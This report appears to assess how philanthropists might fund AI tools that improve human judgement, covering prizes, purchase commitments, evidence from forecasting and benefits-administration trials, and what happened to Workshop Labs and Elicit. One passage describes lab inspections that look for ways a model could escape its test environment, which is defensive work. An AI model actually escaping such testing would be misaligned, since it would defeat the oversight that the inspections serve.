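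Suppliers may also pass the test without helping anyone. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, warns that people will exploit a large prize with badly written conditions. A builder might tune its tool to the tastes of the appeal judges, or pass the test and then switch to a cheaper model. Hidden test cases help prevent the tuning, and yearly tests before each payment help prevent the switch. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known benchmark of abstract puzzles, certifies scores on hidden datasets and has an independent academic panel audit its process.

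All this testing makes Apollo's approach look attractive for tools of judgement. A foundation could pay one agency to use an early version, report problems and ask for changes. The foundation wouldn't have to define good judgement in advance, but it would have to choose the builder and pay even if the tool never became useful.

### Paying for results in AI so far

Most attempts to pay for results in AI safety have been prizes, which reward a result without promising to buy anything afterwards. Delaney thinks prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily check a solution. This makes them a poor fit for policy work and a better fit for problems such as security hardware and ways to verify what a data centre is doing.

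The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) paid $250,000 for eight new safety benchmarks through its SafeBench competition. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the competition attracted nearly 100 entries, or about $2,500 in prize money per entry. That is very cheap, but researchers may have submitted benchmarks they would have built anyway. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, has paid $75,000 this year for work already finished, according to Manifund. These payments can't have caused that work, though they may encourage researchers who hope for future ones.

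The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering much more, $5–20 million, to start inspections between frontier labs. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If others give $10 million, the total reaches $20 million.

*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how an inspection would work. An independent non-governmental organisation with expertise in auditing AI starts and supervises the inspection, and hires one lab to provide specialists and computing power. A second lab agrees to let the inspectors check its security before it releases a model. They look for ways that someone could steal the model or that it could escape from its test environment.

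The prize has no deadline, and the fund will also consider grants to organisations that need money to prepare an inspection. The grants address a common weakness of prizes, since small groups can't afford to work for years in the hope of winning. It is easy to verify that an inspection took place, but harder to know whether it was thorough. An organisation competing for the prize also can't make a lab give access to a competitor, and even $20 million is very little to a frontier lab. The best argument for the prize is that it pays someone to negotiate. Anthropic already plans to host outside evaluators, so the prize would add most if it got labs to accept help from their rivals.

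Promises to buy are rarer. In November 2025 the British government announced an advance market commitment of up to £100 million for AI chips from British companies, but this is meant to help a national industry and has no particular connection with augmentation. Delaney proposes a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. These devices would suit a commitment well because engineers can test whether they work, but someone would also have to persuade data centres to install them.

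CGD lists products that donors could promise to buy or reward for a total of $10–12 billion. The list includes antiviral drugs, a vaccine to reduce methane from livestock and water sensors ($12 million), but no AI tools. CGD says there are too few commitments in general because they are expensive, take time to design and lack institutions to run them. It wants donors to help set up a permanent institution, which could hold the money, write standard contracts and arrange independent tests.

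Small funders need such an institution more than governments do, because a builder has to believe that a foundation will still pay in three years. Meanwhile, the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and their partners could try the caseworker scheme with less than 3% of their $1 billion for public-service AI tools. They may already know agencies that would pay the other $150.

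## AI reasoning tools for the people who make key decisions

A tool for making better decisions might need only a few dozen users to do much good, if they are the right ones, whereas vaccines and encrypted messaging had to reach many people. Suppose that 50 people at a frontier lab and in government have most of the influence over whether the lab releases a dangerous model. A funder whose tool helps those 50 think more clearly could affect the trajectory of AI even if nobody else uses it.

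In this theory of change, a small team builds an augmentation tool, such as one that forecasts the effects of a policy. Lab leaders, officials or their staff use the tool, which improves their judgement and leads them to make an important decision differently.

Running such a tool costs little. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes paying $8 for a detailed AI forecast. At that price, ten forecasts a week for each of the 50 people would cost about $200,000 a year.

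### How quickly the odds shrink

Suppose a foundation spends $3 million on a tool to improve one decision. Each probability below is invented and applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The team builds a tool that beats what the users already have | 50% | 50% |
| The right people use it before they decide | 30% | 15% |
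| It improves their judgement on this question | 40% | 6% |
| Their better judgement changes the decision | 10% | 0.6% |

None of the steps looks hopeless, but the whole plan has a 0.6% chance of working. At those odds, each changed decision costs an average of $500 million, which would be cheap if it prevented a catastrophe but far too expensive for almost anything else.

The plan looks much better if people keep using the tool. Over 20 similar decisions, the foundation could expect to change 0.12 decisions in total, or one for every $25 million spent. But the tool might make people's judgement worse. If the chance of that is 20%, and bad advice changes decisions as often as good advice does, the harm could cancel half the benefit.

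Doubling any of the four chances doubles the result. The foundation can at most double the first, but it might more than double the last by choosing a decision that the people making it haven't already settled.

### Forethought's case for building them

Forethought argued for this kind of work in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, an essay about existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Forethought considers rapid AI progress the greatest source of these risks, but thinks three groups of AI applications could help people manage them.

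| Group | Examples | How they might help |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic tools, for understanding the world | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with moral philosophy | Leaders see problems coming and agree on the facts |
| Coordination tools | Automated negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy | Rivals find agreements they prefer to a race, and keep them |
| Tools for a specific risk | Automated AI safety research, information security, screening for dangerous viruses | Protection keeps up with the threat |

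Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote the essay with Owen Cotton-Barratt, has explained how a negotiation tool might work. Each side would give an AI delegate its preferences and tell it what it may reveal. The delegates would go through far more proposals than human negotiators have time for, then bring the best ones back for approval. A similar system could inspect a rival country's data centre, report only whether the rival was keeping its promises, and then have its memory erased.

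Forethought suggests four ways to make useful applications arrive sooner:

- **Data.** Builders can collect examples of good work, including the notes and conversations that researchers normally throw away, and create benchmarks.
- **Scaffolding.** They can write software that guides a model through a task, or give it extra training.
- **Computing power.** As AI does more of the research, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets. Advocates can ask lab leaders and governments to reserve some for protective uses.
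- **Adoption.** Builders can improve the interface, protect users' privacy, earn a trusted name and prepare institutions to use the tool.

Asking for computing power could be the cheapest of these, since it mainly takes persuasion. But it depends on access to the same few leaders and on their willingness to give up computing power their own teams want.

Forethought thinks about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, and that the share could eventually exceed half. It argues that this work directs large amounts of AI labour towards protection, that few people do it, and that many projects can proceed at once without competing for the same political openings. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, draws heavily on the essay in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (September 2025), but asks for only "a few hundred" people. It also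 points out that the field is immature, offers few jobs and could do some harm.

The 30% figure is a judgement, not a calculation. It also includes people who automate safety research, and that work could be useful even if leaders' decisions never improved. Someone could therefore accept the figure and still doubt that tools for decision-makers will work.

### A forecast in five minutes

Small teams have already managed the first step in forecasting. Alexander asked an AI system from the startup FutureSearch how likely respiratory infections among Americans were to halve by 2040. Five minutes later it gave an estimate of 7% and cited 212 sources. A system from another startup, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 5–10%.

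These forecasts could all be wrong in the same way, so tournaments are better evidence. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI a 15% chance of winning the site's summer tournament. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. By then, AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

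Leaders often need a harder kind of forecast, one that predicts what would happen under each of their options. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Suppose a lab wants to know whether delaying a model by two months would make an accident less likely. The lab will either delay or not, so nobody can check the forecasts for both choices. Past cases can also mislead, because labs tend to delay the models that worry them most. Delayed models might therefore cause more accidents even if every delay had reduced the risk.

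Forethought's later *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool for such questions. It would run hundreds of simulated futures, with AI playing the people involved, and look for the points where a different choice matters. Forethought thinks a basic version is feasible now, but admits it would be hard to tell whether the simulations were informative or just coherent stories.

### Who uses AI in government and the labs

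Officials already use AI a lot, though mostly general assistants for routine work. In 2025 a British trial with 20,000 civil servants estimated that AI could save each of them nearly two working weeks a year. *Generative AI rollout in government* (Sturdy and Dobson) reports that AI has since moved from pilots to large-scale use. But writing a briefing faster may not improve the advice an official gives.

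There is less evidence that AI helps with harder work. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that almost two thirds of users thought Microsoft's assistant suited basic administrative tasks, but that its value for complex work was limited, partly because of privacy and security restrictions. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports on a survey of professionals who study possible futures for governments and other organisations. It found that 60–69% used AI for early research. The professionals considered it good at gathering and summarising information but incapable of true judgement.

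Policy Atlas is closer to what a small funder might support. Nesta, a British charity, built it to find and summarise evidence on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that officials, including 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care, tried the tool on live policy questions for several weeks. So a niche builder can get a tool into a ministry. The team studied how people used it and interviewed some of them, which is a sensible way to improve a product but can't show whether any policy got better.

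It is less clear how much the most senior people use such tools. The head of a foresight team in Britain's Cabinet Office, writing for the Government Analysis Function, presents ministers using analytical AI directly as one scenario for the next five years. The Institute for Government, a think tank, expects ministers who consult chatbots to challenge their officials more. It thinks this could either be very useful or leave ministers attached to superficial talking points.

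The highest-stakes use is military, where these tools may speed up decisions without improving judgement. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) reports that the United States has used AI decision support in its war against Iran to get information to commanders faster and speed up targeting.

No frontier lab seems to have published evidence that its leaders use a reasoning tool for major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Alexander does mention that Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models, which suggests some demand for good forecasts.

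### When AI help improves judgement

*AI-augmented predictions* reports an experiment in which 991 people made forecasts with AI help. Some used an assistant that followed the methods of superforecasters, and others used a "noisy" one instructed to be overconfident. A control group used a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. Both assistants improved accuracy, by 24–28% according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Boosts Human Forecasting Accuracy by 24-28%*. Excluding one unusual question that distorted the comparison between them, the gains were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the noisy one.

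It is odd that an overconfident assistant helped so much. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment didn't isolate the reason. People may have benefited from the facts the assistant supplied, or from thinking about the question for longer.

A smaller, more recent study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), found that the benefit depends heavily on how people use the AI. Its 78 participants worked in teams of three and made individual forecasts on real prediction-market questions. The table gives their Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 25.

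| How people worked | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the AI's answer with little further thought | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone | no people | 5.5 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 13.6 on average, hardly better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. People who wanted confirmation of their first guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. The few who argued with the AI did extremely well. They were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong.

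This was a pilot with two groups of only nine people. Ming also sorted people by how they had worked, so the study doesn't show whether training someone to argue with the AI would make them equally accurate. Still, on questions like these, most users would have made better forecasts by accepting the model's number, which is awkward for anyone who wants augmentation tools to keep people in charge. A person would still have to choose the question and decide what to do about the answer.

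Ming gave another 30 people a model that refused to answer and prompted them to reason for themselves. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth, compared with 21% in the main study. But those who would have copied the AI did no better than people without an AI, and users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10. A feature that improves the third step of the theory of change can therefore undermine the second, because a busy minister can open a different chatbot.

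### When it makes judgement worse

Management experience doesn't seem to protect people from making worse judgments with AI. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked to colleagues. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Talking to colleagues made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. The study covered only one share price over one month, and the optimistic forecasts would have looked better if the price had jumped. The extra confidence is more worrying, because it might carry over to other questions.

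AI advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), it cut the share of "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points. The share of correct answers fell by 17 points, or by 11 when more was at stake. The drop in accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong, so a more accurate tool would do less damage. But leaders face many questions that nobody can answer yet, and "I don't know" may be the most useful answer an adviser can give to those.

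People find it hard to tell which AI advice to trust. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Seeing the AI's two best guesses raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI got right, but brought no clear gain on those it got wrong. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes a study in which AI advice helped stronger entrepreneurs but lowered the revenue and profit of weaker ones, who tended to follow the AI's generic suggestions.

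Better incentives may reduce over-reliance on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes the problem partly to how people are rewarded when they work with AI, and finds that changing those rewards reduced over-reliance and improved joint performance. A funder could suggest that an agency score its analysts' forecasts, to give them a reason to question a doubtful number from an AI tool.

### Officials who liked a tool that didn't help

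The closest trial to real government work took place at Colorado's labour department. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool for officials who decide unemployment benefit claims (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). It suggested questions for the worker or employer, which the official then edited. Eight officials worked on 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. The department's reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the officials had written with the tool.

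All eight officials found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it made no clear difference to the average quality of their work, and it saved only about four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two officials said the tool often suggested topics they had missed, and their work did improve, catching up with that of their colleagues.

Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to what the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the original in 31%. That result alone doesn't show that the tool helped, because officials working without AI in the trial beat the originals by a similar margin, 56% to 26%. These officials may have been unusually skilled, had more time or taken more care because someone was watching.

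The tool might have helped more with a stronger model, but it ran on a small one because the claims data had to stay inside the agency's own system. In a pre-registered experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, staff using generative AI finished a document-understanding task faster, and their answers were 17% higher in quality. But *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports mixed evidence across this task and a data analysis task.

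### From better advice to a different decision

There is no good evidence that improving people's judgement with reasoning tools changes policy or decisions at AI labs. No published trial seems to have tracked a tool's effects that far.

*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a planned trial in Sri Lanka that will give 30 officials a tool for searching policy documents and evaluations, and compare them with 30 who don't get it. The tool will be available until September 2027. The main results will come from questionnaires about attitudes and practice, though researchers will also check how officials use evidence in policy documents. With so few people, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect, about 0.73 standard deviations or more. It won't measure whether the policies themselves are better.

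Even a much better forecast may not reach the person who makes the decision. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes how officials in a central government first monitor an issue, then discuss whether to escalate it, and then write to senior leaders, who decide what to do. The person using the tool may be several steps below those leaders, and advice can stall at any step for political or procedural reasons.

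The leader may also fully understand the problem but have other reasons not to act. As Alexander points out, governments keep many policies that no honest expert supports, so one more expert may change nothing. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause because of competition, not because it lacked a forecast.

Coordination tools are the best reply to this objection, because they can change what is sensible for a leader to do. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries often fight because they can't share information or make promises the other side believes. If each of two labs could check that the other had stopped training, both could pause without falling behind the other. The tool alone would be far from enough, since the labs would have to give it access. Nobody seems to have used an AI negotiator or inspector for an agreement between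 frontier labs yet.

Funders can also look for decisions where leaders already have an interest in choosing well. Vaintrob gives the example of schools that kept their windows closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. No political party gains when its voters die, so good advice about ventilation might have met little resistance.

Distrust would remain a problem. When Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided AI forecasters probably weren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he noticed the irony of rejecting the first forecast that seriously challenged his views. A leader with a career at stake would find it even easier to reject an unwelcome forecast.

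### Whether a general chatbot is enough

In November Alexander estimated that general chatbots were about six months behind specialised forecasting tools, and he expected the chatbots to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. A philanthropist who funds another forecasting tool may therefore gain very little time before commercial products match it. Traders will also pay for good forecasts, so startups have a reason to build these tools without a grant.

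80,000 Hours suggests working on tools with less commercial value, such as those for ethical reasoning or for forecasts that nobody can trade on. It also warns that if people wait for frontier models to become good enough, the tools may arrive after AI has become dangerous.

Getting an institution to adopt a tool will probably stay hard for longer than building one. A general chatbot was no use to Colorado's officials if it meant sending claims data outside the agency. Forethought adds that someone inside the organisation has to stake their reputation on a new tool, so a builder needs to find that person and learn what they want. A small team could do this for one ministry while a frontier lab sells to thousands of companies.

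Vaintrob suggests working through chatbots instead. A funder could pay for a test of how much better informed people are after using one, and hope that labs compete for the best score. That would reach leaders through products they already have, but the funder couldn't choose which leaders it reached or which decisions it affected.

### Better tools for people with bad aims

Governments could use tools designed to prevent wars to help win them instead. Forethought's worry about small cliques is another example of possible misuse, and its first essay also warns that commitment tools could make extortion threats more credible. Its *Design sketches* adds that if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the rich could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. 80,000 Hours worries that better forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, and considers fact-checking a safer project.

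80,000 Hours replies that few people are truly malicious. It thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, unforeseen consequences or a failure to find a better deal. Decision tools, in its view, should reduce all three. This is plausible for most users, but a small group trying to seize power needs only one good tool. Both organisations therefore want the tools to be widely available.

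That conflicts with the plan's main attraction, which was that it needed so few users. Giving the best forecasts to 50 powerful people is cheap, but it also gives them an advantage over everyone who is supposed to hold them to account. Sharing one tool widely has a different risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that if many people privately consult the same AI, they may all make the same mistakes. *AI-augmented predictions* found no consistent sign that people's forecasts became less varied, but the result could be different in a society that relied on one system for years.

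A funder could reduce both risks by offering a choice of forecasters to the leaders and to the people who check on them, such as legislators' staff, regulators and journalists. At $8 a forecast, giving 5,000 of these people one forecast a week would cost about $2 million a year. That is ten times the cost of serving the original 50, but a small funder could still afford it.

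## Workshop Labs and Elicit: what happens when large firms buy or copy

A niche builder whose tool works well tends to attract larger firms, which may buy the company mainly for its staff (an acqui-hire) or add the idea to their own products (feature cloning). Workshop Labs, a San Francisco startup that trained private AI models for individuals, joined the much larger Thinking Machines in April 2026. Elicit, which helps scientists find and compare research papers, is still independent, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer their own research tools.

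### A company to keep people valuable

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published an essay series called *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil money tend to neglect their citizens because they don't depend on the citizens' work. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago explained how AI could have the same effect. Firms would replace their most junior staff first and then work upwards, and people whose labour had lost its value would have little to bargain with. The interviewer objected that societies look after pensioners, who don't work either. Drago replied that pensioners earned that protection through decades of work, and that he didn't want everyone to become a pensioner for life whose support depended on the next election.

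Drago, who thinks people can still steer AI, co-founded Workshop Labs to build an alternative. Its product, Garden, was a personal model that learned a user's style and knowledge from their emails, documents and calendar. Workshop Labs promised to do this "in complete privacy".

Built In's *Workshop Labs* lists only five employees. The company went through the accelerator Seldon Labs, whose first group of startups raised more than $10 million in total, so Workshop Labs probably raised a few million. Seldon claims that the funding round would have failed without its help, and says Workshop Labs reported this independently. Seldon had received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the previous year, along with private investment. Philanthropy therefore seems to have paid very little of the cost, though it may have helped at an important moment.

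By March 2026 the team had made it much cheaper to train a large model on someone's data. On the forum Hacker News, a team member, addiefoote8, wrote that they had raised the training speed of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, from 125 to 6,660 tokens (fragments of words) a second on one server. If a person's files come to 5 million tokens and the server costs $24 an hour, one pass through the files would take about 11 hours and cost $267 at the old speed, and take 12 and a half minutes and cost $5 at the new one. The old speed was from the team's own first attempt, but addiefoote8 also wrote that the code was cheaper per token than any training service on the market, including Thinking Machines' Tinker.

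A month later the team joined Thinking Machines. Drago had said they would publish the code within a week or two, once they had checked that it wouldn't make biological weapons much easier to develop. It isn't clear whether they published it.

### What Thinking Machines has released since

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines in 2025. The company raised $2 billion in its first five months, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Its first product, Tinker, lets developers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without managing the hardware. In March 2026 NVIDIA agreed to invest in the company and supply it with at least a gigawatt of computing systems, with the first systems due early next year. A gigawatt could power roughly 100,000 servers like the one Workshop Labs used in its test.

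The buyer already shared some of the startup's aims. A month before the team arrived, Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines was focusing on tools that work directly with people rather than on full automation. In July the company published its mission in an essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which cites *The Intelligence Curse* for the argument that powerful institutions lose their reason to care about people they don't need. The essay also criticises how the industry measures progress, because charts like METR's record what AI can do alone and not what people and AI achieve together.

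The citation is good evidence that Drago and Laine's ideas reached the company, but not that an acquisition was necessary, since anyone could read the essays for free.

Five days later the company released a model called Inkling and published its weights. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as a good base for customisation, though not the strongest available. It has 975 billion parameters and needs a very expensive server. A smaller model came out in November. Constantin's *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026) describes how this open model wrote a flight simulator on a laptop during a flight. Someone who runs a model on her own laptop doesn't have to send her files to anyone, which is close to what Workshop Labs wanted.

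But Thinking Machines also promotes Inkling for autonomous work. In one demonstration, staff asked it to retrain itself never to use the letter *e*. The model wrote the data, ran the training and checked the result. In another, an agent filled in a job application from a saved profile.

A less obvious change is in who owns the customised model. Drago wanted the worker to control it. The Thinking Machines essay mentions individuals too, but its business case is mostly about organisations that own an AI and tailor it to their goals. An insurer could use Tinker to train a model on its assessors' decisions and then need fewer assessors. The essay says AI should work with employees and not replace them, but a customer that downloads the weights can use the model as it likes. Thinking Machines doesn't seem to have released anything like Garden for individuals.

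### Elicit and the labs' research tools

Elicit began inside Ought, a nonprofit that first studied how to answer hard questions by splitting them into small pieces for many people to work on separately. The idea came from Paul Christiano, who later helped design responsible scaling policies. Open Philanthropy gave Ought more than $3 million between 2018 and 2020. Ought then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build Elicit, a research assistant that could search for papers and pull out the details a researcher asked for.

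In 2023 Elicit split from Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. It raised $9 million, and Ought kept a stake. Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising 9m in seed funding* reports that Ought thought the split was the best way to pursue its mission, because Elicit could now raise money to grow.

The large labs released their own tools soon afterwards. Google launched Deep Research in December 2024, OpenAI launched a product with the same name in February 2025, and Anthropic followed in April. A user asks a question, and an agent searches the web for a few minutes, then writes a report with references.

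Elicit raised another $22 million in the month of OpenAI's launch, at a valuation of $100 million, and reported over 400,000 users a month. It has kept growing. Elicit now claims 5 million users, according to the jobs site Simplify. That presumably includes everyone who ever signed up, so it isn't comparable with the monthly figure. A better comparison is the figure of over 800,000 people who had tried the tool, from an older page on the website of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. No reliable revenue figure is public, so outsiders can't tell how many users pay.

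Elicit responded to the labs partly by specialising. It added a search of clinical trials in July 2025 and, that December, a tool for systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find and assess every study on a question. Simplify reports that Elicit introduced new plans for teams and large companies in August 2026. Elicit still misses relevant studies in tests of systematic reviews, according to Simplify, and this is a serious weakness for a company that sells thoroughness.

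Some of Elicit's design choices still reflect Ought's concern with good reasoning. James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, says that when a user opens a paper, the tool looks for others that reached different conclusions. It also doesn't rank papers higher for being cited often, so a good study by an unknown researcher has a better chance of being seen. But in December 2025 Elicit launched its own research agents, for jobs such as surveying a company's competitors. Competition may be pushing Elicit to build products like those it once offered an alternative to.

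### Copying or arriving independently

The labs probably didn't copy Elicit. In December 2021, when Elicit was still new, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources. Three labs later released similar products within about four months of each other, soon after models became much better at long chains of reasoning. That improvement seems to have prompted all three releases, though OpenAI's choice of name suggests the labs also copied each other.

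The products also differ. Elicit is best known for a table with one row for each paper and one column for each question, and it links answers to the sentences they came from. A lab that wanted to clone Elicit would have started with that table, but the labs' agents wrote essays based on the open web. Google must have known about Elicit, since Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was an early investor, but that is weak evidence that Google copied it.

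If so, Ought had little influence on what the labs built. Its main effect seems to have been giving researchers a specialised tool about a year earlier than they would otherwise have had one. The labs didn't offer a general tool until about three years after Ought's, but a startup called Consensus opened a search tool similar to Ought's in 2022.

Some builders want to be copied, as Signal did when WhatsApp adopted its protocol. But Elicit needs customers, so it loses money when a lab copies the convenient part of its product. The public also gains little if the lab leaves out the search for contrary evidence.

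### Rented models, expensive people and impatient money

Many niche builders pay a frontier lab for the model inside their product, and the lab can start selling the same product. Suppose a research report uses $2 of model time, which costs the lab $1 to provide. The builder charges $3, so it and the lab each earn $1. If the lab sells its own report for $2, it still earns $1, but the builder would earn nothing at that price. The lab can also include the report in a subscription that people already pay for.

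Builders can reduce this dependence by using open models or shared resources. Elicit, for example, searched over 200 million papers through Semantic Scholar, which belongs to the nonprofit Ai2. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, is another option. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the startup Mantic used Tinker to train forecasting models, but this means Mantic is renting from Thinking Machines. The investor Tunguz notes in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common* that Inkling is free but Thinking Machines charges for customising it, so the company has a reason to keep builders on its platform.

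Losing staff is an even bigger problem, because no small funder can protect a team from the sums large firms can offer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 people at Inflection, which made a friendly personal chatbot called Pi. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, or over $9 million per employee, mainly to license Inflection's models. Google reportedly discussed paying $1.5 billion for Mechanize, about 165 times the funding Mechanize had announced.

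Thinking Machines can't either. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in 2025. In January 2026 the company parted with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Less than an hour later, OpenAI announced that he and another co-founder, Luke Metz, were returning to OpenAI, according to Axios. Five people who join such a company to protect their mission may find that the colleagues who shared it have left.

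Investors add a different kind of pressure. A venture fund might pay $5 million for a quarter of a company that makes a good augmentation tool and earns a steady profit of $2 million a year. A foundation would be delighted with that result, but the fund would need ten years to get its money back, even if the company paid out all its profit. Most venture funds have to return money to their own investors in about that time, so they want the company to become enormous or sell itself.

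### What to watch after a takeover

On the pessimistic reading, the Workshop Labs deal removed an independent competitor. The startup had just announced that it could undercut Tinker, and its staff now work for Tinker's owner. Other builders lost a possible supplier, and people who wanted a private model of their own lost a company devoted to making one.

The optimistic reading is that five people would never have trained a competitive model on their own, and can now work at a company that does. Their cheaper training methods could reach every Tinker customer. Thinking Machines could have hired other people, so it presumably valued what this team knew.

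Some of the evidence that would separate these readings is public.

| What to check | Sign that the ideas survived | Thinking Machines so far |
|---|---|---|
| Product | It offers individuals a private model that learns from their files | Nothing like Garden, but a laptop model someone could build it on |
| Price | Fine-tuning large models gets much cheaper | Unclear |
| Control | Customers can take a customised model elsewhere | Inkling's weights are public |
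| Tests | It reports how well people work with its models | Inkling's launch chart covers ten tests, apparently all of the model alone |
| Staff | The team stays and works on personal models | Too early to judge |

So far, the general idea of AI that its users can own and change has done well, but the plan to give it to individual workers has not. The test results would be the most informative sign, because Thinking Machines complains that the industry measures the wrong thing. The company says a lab alone can't measure how well people and AI work together, since each organisation has to judge whether the AI helps. This is fair, but the company could still publish trials it ran with a few customers.

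### Charters, open code and nonprofit owners

Seldon says it helped its startups re-incorporate as public benefit corporations. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, the directors of such a company must weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects against shareholders' profits. This helps directors who want to refuse a high offer from a buyer they distrust, but it does much less to restrain those who want to accept, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also turn the company back into an ordinary corporation.

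Public benefit status can't keep staff from leaving, either. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft still hired most of its staff. Workshop Labs' staff moved from one public benefit corporation to another when they joined Thinking Machines. Choosing investors carefully may help more. Seldon says it blocked one investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying a startup's mission within two years, though that number is a guess.

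A nonprofit that owns part of a company can recover money from a sale more easily than it can protect the product. If it owned 15% of a company that sold for $100 million, Elicit's valuation in 2025, it would receive $15 million. That is nearly five times what Open Philanthropy gave Ought in those early years, and it could pay for a new independent tool. But 15% of the votes wouldn't be enough to stop the sale. The nonprofit would need a written right to veto a sale or a change of purpose, and directors independent enough to use it. A veto would make the company harder to sell, so investors would pay less for their shares.

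Open-source release is the hardest protection to undo, because a buyer can't recall code that other people have already copied. It works only if the code is released before the team leaves. Funders could make it a condition of a grant that the builder regularly deposit its code with an independent body, which would publish the latest version if the company was sold or dropped the product. That body could also run the kind of safety check Workshop Labs was doing in March and withhold anything dangerous.

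Such a condition would cost little, but some founders would refuse it because buyers pay more for code that nobody else has. Published code also needs upkeep. Workshop Labs, for example, wrote its training code for a single model. A funder who wants the alternative to survive should set aside enough money to pay one or two engineers for a year after the original team leaves.
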